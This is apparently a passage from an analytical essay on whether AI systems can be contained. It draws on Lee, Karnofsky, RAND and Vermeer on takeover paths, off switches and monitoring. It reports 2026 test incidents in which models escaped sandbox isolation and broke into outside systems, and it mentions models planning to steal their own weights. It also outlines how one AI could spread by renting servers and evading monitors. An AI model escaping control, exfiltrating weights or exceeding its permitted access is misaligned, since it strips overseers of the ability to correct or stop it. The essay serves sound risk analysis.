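In tests like these, the model runs on servers in a data centre and sends commands to a separate test machine, which carries them out and returns the results. The machines that were online by mistake were the test machines, not the servers running the models. Even in a properly sealed test, Anthropic allows the test machine one outside connection, to the interface it uses to exchange messages with the model. The isolation was supposed to confine the model's tools, and the size of the hardware running the model did not affect whether the isolation worked.

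These incidents therefore test the effect of a network connection, not of physical size. A model on a pocket computer would have found the same opening if someone had plugged the computer into the same network. It would have been slower, but not by enough to matter much in runs that lasted at least ten hours. The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens while it considered whether the internet was real, which would take the 300-gram computer about 46 minutes at 18 tokens a second. However, a model small enough for that computer might not have been able to use the opening as well, because the four Claude models were among the most capable of their time. They needed only basic techniques to get into other people's systems, but they had to keep working towards a goal for hundreds of actions after their first attempts had failed.

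## The proposal to guard physical infrastructure instead of the AI

When isolation failed in the 2026 tests, the remaining barriers were those protecting what the models tried to reach, such as PyPI's security systems and the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued for concentrating on this kind of barrier from the start in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023). Lee calls the approach "physicalism" and argues that people should keep firm control of the physical world, whatever AIs exist. He says they should protect power plants and factories from hacking, and be cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, which an AI might one day take over.

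The proposal depends on the disputed claim that an AI which starts without factories, workers or weapons will stay weak, however clever and well connected it is.

### Why Lee thinks cleverness is not enough

Lee's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of weapon, but he couldn't build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. An AI with an idea for a weapon would need similar help, and that help would be harder to get if the AI wanted to keep control of the weapon.

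Lee accepts that an AI could trick some people into sending it money or secrets. But he thinks a large project needs co-conspirators who will work for months or years without telling their families, and he doubts that an AI that has no friends and can't meet anyone in person could inspire such loyalty. The Manhattan Project doesn't support this point well, because most of its workers didn't know they were building a bomb. Like the painters the AI shopkeeper hired, they needed wages and a believable employer. Szilard lacked a government's money and authority, which would be harder for an AI to get than workers.

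In another of Lee's examples, a modern weapons expert travels back 100,000 years and starves or is killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. A gun depends on mines, metalworking and layers of tools that no individual can supply. This is a good argument that human power comes from large, specialised societies. But an AI would arrive in a world that already has the mines and machine tools, and it could rent some of them.

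Lee also argues that an AI needs people more than they need it. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that depended on it. Robots couldn't take over the repairs, because there were too few of them, most could do only one job, and they broke down too. Lee expected this to change over decades, which would leave time to react. This dependence gives an AI with long-term plans a reason to leave people alive, but it doesn't restrain an AI that causes damage while trying to finish a task, as the models in the 2026 tests did.

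### Hacking as a nuisance

To judge the present danger, Lee asked a cybersecurity expert to name the most important recent attacks on physical facilities. The expert named three from the previous 15 years, one of which was Stuxnet. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021, an attack on the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol across the south-eastern United States, closed the pipeline for a few days.

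Lee found the list reassuring. He wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would still be a nuisance rather than a threat to human existence. There were three attacks in 15 years, so 100 times as many would be 20 a year, or about one every 18 days. An attack ten times as bad as the Ukrainian one could leave two million people without power for several hours. Attacks of that size and frequency would be a serious burden, but a large country could survive them.

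The calculation assumes that repair crews can deal with each attack before the next. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives a reason to doubt this. Publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected, and Sulmeyer thinks a shortage of experts has been the main constraint and that AI will ease it. An attacker with enough expert help could hit many plants at once. Recovery might also be slower than in Ukraine, since few operators in the survey mentioned earlier could run their plants by hand for more than two days.

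Lee proposes fairly ordinary remedies. Computers that control safety-critical equipment should run on a separate network, with human workers on site. Armed forces should keep human operators in control of drones. Self-driving cars might need a manual override, and if nobody can secure them, governments might have to limit their number. A separate network makes an attack harder but not impossible, as Stuxnet demonstrated.

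These precautions also help against criminals and hostile governments, so they are worth taking even if no AI ever goes wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences that could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm would work whoever had built it and whatever its owner wanted. They would even work against open-weight models, which nobody can confine once they are released.

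The disadvantage of physicalism is that it has to protect every target that any AI might attack, whereas a box only has to contain one AI. Companies are also connecting more equipment to AI, some of it through Anthropic's hardware standard. Each new connection is useful to its owner, who would have to weigh that benefit against a risk shared by everyone to follow Lee's advice.

### Capability and power

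Similarly, *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides "intelligence" into capability and power (the ability to change one's surroundings). They think this distinction undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

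That September, their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, restated the argument. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model can't make a five-year clinical trial finish in a week, for example, or give itself the legal right to sign a lease. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how fast AI improves than about what people let it do.

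Some of their other claims look weaker after 2026. They wrote that controlling an AI without first getting its goals right "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In their favor, checking whether a test machine is online takes no scientific breakthrough, but Anthropic and its contractor still failed to do it. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the fundraising contest described earlier, an AI outdid professional fundraisers, though the sums were only pennies.

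Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how AI could contribute to disaster and what might prevent it. They summarise the ingredients of power as a function:

effective power = *F*(capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination; surroundings)

They don't specify *F*, and they stress that more of one ingredient need not mean more risk, so nobody can use the expression to calculate anything. But it separates the ingredients that a host's size affects from those it doesn't. A small host limits the AI's capability and the number of copies that can work together, but it doesn't affect whether the owner gives the AI a credit card.

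In a section on the objection that "AI Has No Body", Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robot body as one of several ways to affect the world, alongside software, organisations and people. Experiments have shown that language models can choose and use software tools, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't prove the models could run critical infrastructure reliably. An AI's physical effects depend on what its connections allow it to do.

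### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks that AIs without bodies could gain physical power even if they were no cleverer than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and for the same reason about the AIs, which could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and financial trading.

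His argument depends heavily on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained one can use the same computers to run many copies:

copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds). That is 6% of his figure for the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

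He adapted these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which an AI able to do almost any intellectual task appears around 2036. The training figure is ten times the report's central estimate of the computation available by then, and the figure for running each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. The number of copies is proportional to the training figure. If training took 10²⁶ operations and each copy needed the same computation to run, the computers could run about 32,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of a large company.

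Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He leaves their reasons to other essays, because he wants to show only that the AIs could succeed. Without that assumption, the 300 million copies might be useful workers, and many of them could help guard against the others.

Karnofsky and Lee both think that AIs would be dangerous if they controlled property, machines and weapons. Lee starts with an AI that has none of these and advises people not to provide them. Karnofsky expects people to provide them anyway, because using AI throughout the economy is profitable. By late 2026 companies had given agents bank cards, staff and laboratory equipment, which supports Karnofsky's forecast. But those agents had small budgets and mostly lost money, so they were far from having the economic power he describes.

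### What remains with only one host

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AI starts in the data centres that trained it, not in one small object. The pocket computer described earlier can perform at most 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, that is enough to run one copy, and almost enough for two, if the model fits in the computer's memory. Running 317 million copies would take more than 160 million of these computers.

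An AI on that one computer could still recruit allies, earn money and operate machines remotely, because these need a connection but not a large population. It would have only the working time of one or two people, though it could write faster than a person, hold several hundred conversations a day and never sleep. That might be enough to run a fraud or a small business, or to do serious damage through a badly protected control system, but it wouldn't be enough to produce more than a country does.

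In an appendix, Karnofsky considers a similar case in which people cautiously create only a few AIs. He worries that a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find human allies, and use its earnings to rent more machines. From outside, this might look like an ordinary group of people renting servers for financial trading. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky thinks this world might even be more dangerous than one full of AIs, because the first AI to get free would have little competition for computers.

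In that scenario, the AI gains power by no longer depending on one host. It has to send its weights over a connection, which can take minutes or months depending on the connection's speed, and find machines that can run them. It might avoid both problems by renting another company's model and giving it instructions, although that company could monitor the work or close the account. The small computer would then limit the AI much more in its first days than after a year with an open connection.

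### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario.

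They asked whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They set a very high bar, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors too. They couldn't rule out extinction through engineered diseases or deliberate, extreme global warming, but judged that either would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

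The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Physicalism aims to deny an AI the second of these, control of the physical systems. The last is surviving without people, which is Lee's point about repairs. A pocket computer has a slight advantage over a data centre because it uses so little power that a few solar panels and a battery could keep it running until a part failed. But it couldn't maintain the factories, networks and vehicles it would need to continue its campaign.

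We can infer little about lesser harm from the study, because the team didn't count even the collapse of society as extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain risk. Like Lee, he recommends precautions that would help even if AI never posed this threat: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the chemicals that warm the climate most, and better monitoring for pandemics.

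### Unplugging one machine or thousands

If an AI runs only on one known computer, anyone who can reach that computer can stop the AI. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a simple off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, find the components responsible, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. When the AI runs on one small box on a desk, usually only identifying the danger in time is difficult.

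Even an AI that isn't resisting can be hard to switch off completely once it runs in many places. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an OpenAI engineer discovering that GPT-4 has gone rogue. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several services for software developers, spread over data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, and both companies might have had unlisted experimental ones. If staff had a 99% chance of finding each of 100 separate copies, they would find all of them only 37% of the time. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident, as happened in 2016 when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay for posting offensive messages, then mistakenly put it back online a week later.

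In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways the United States might be able to respond quickly and alone in the extreme case of a hostile AI that has spread around the world.

One way to fight the AI would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged computers and power grids. By Vermeer's rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

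Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and work together. But the internet has no single centre to shut down. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, along with hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. A capable AI might find routes that still worked. Even a complete shutdown would leave the existing copies running, and it would disrupt banking, public safety and much else that people depend on.

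The United States might also release other software to use up the computing power the AI needs, or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. Software strong enough to defeat the AI might also escape control, and safeguards to prevent that might make the software too weak.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and, above all, try to prevent such a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, but thinks that something like cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. Unplugging one box therefore differs from fighting a worldwide AI mainly in whether authorities know where the AI runs and can reach those places.

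Some companies are building kill switches that act at other points between an AI's output and its effects. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs to use other systems, so it can work without anyone finding the host. It protects only systems that check those credentials.

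Another proposal would build the switch into the chips that run the AI. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that run only with a valid licence. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to cooperate to build this mechanism into all of them. This might stop an AI that needs a data centre, but it wouldn't stop one small enough to run on older or simpler chips.

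### Whether people would press the switch

A switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed half every time. OpenAI's newer system alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause its activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, but the company already knew about that incident when it made the comparison.

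The people responsible may also disagree or delay. Second Thoughts points out that shutting down a useful AI harms particular people, such as customers and shareholders, while the benefit is protection from a disaster that might never have happened. If the shutdown prevents a disaster, nobody sees it, so critics can call the shutdown unnecessary. Decision-makers can also go ahead despite warnings, as NASA did in 1986 when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in the cold and the crew died.

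The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and then reinstated him under pressure. The board had the legal power to remove him but not enough support to make the decision last. One reader replied that the board lost its support only when it became clear that it had no good reason to fire him, and that people would accept switching off an AI if there were a good reason to. The objection is fair because clear evidence of danger would change many minds. But the evidence may not become clear until late, especially if the AI is hiding what it does.

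*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies have already missed chances to shut a model down. When they observed models planning to steal their own weights, they explained each case away, for instance by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived, and kept the models running. Some of those explanations may have been correct, but a company that earns money from a model has a reason to prefer them.

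Once hospitals, banks or power companies depend on an AI, switching it off can itself cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work without the AI, and practice in switching over to them. Second Thoughts proposes that an independent body with clear criteria decide whether to switch off an AI, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. It also proposes keeping AI out of critical systems.

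The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that current AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas, including working without supervision. The incidents that came to light in July were consistent with both findings, since the models worked alone for hours but Anthropic saw no sign that its own models had tried to escape.

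A pocket computer usually has one owner and few users, so unplugging it would cause less protest than shutting down a service with millions of customers. Its owner may also be the only person watching it and the person least willing to believe that something is wrong.
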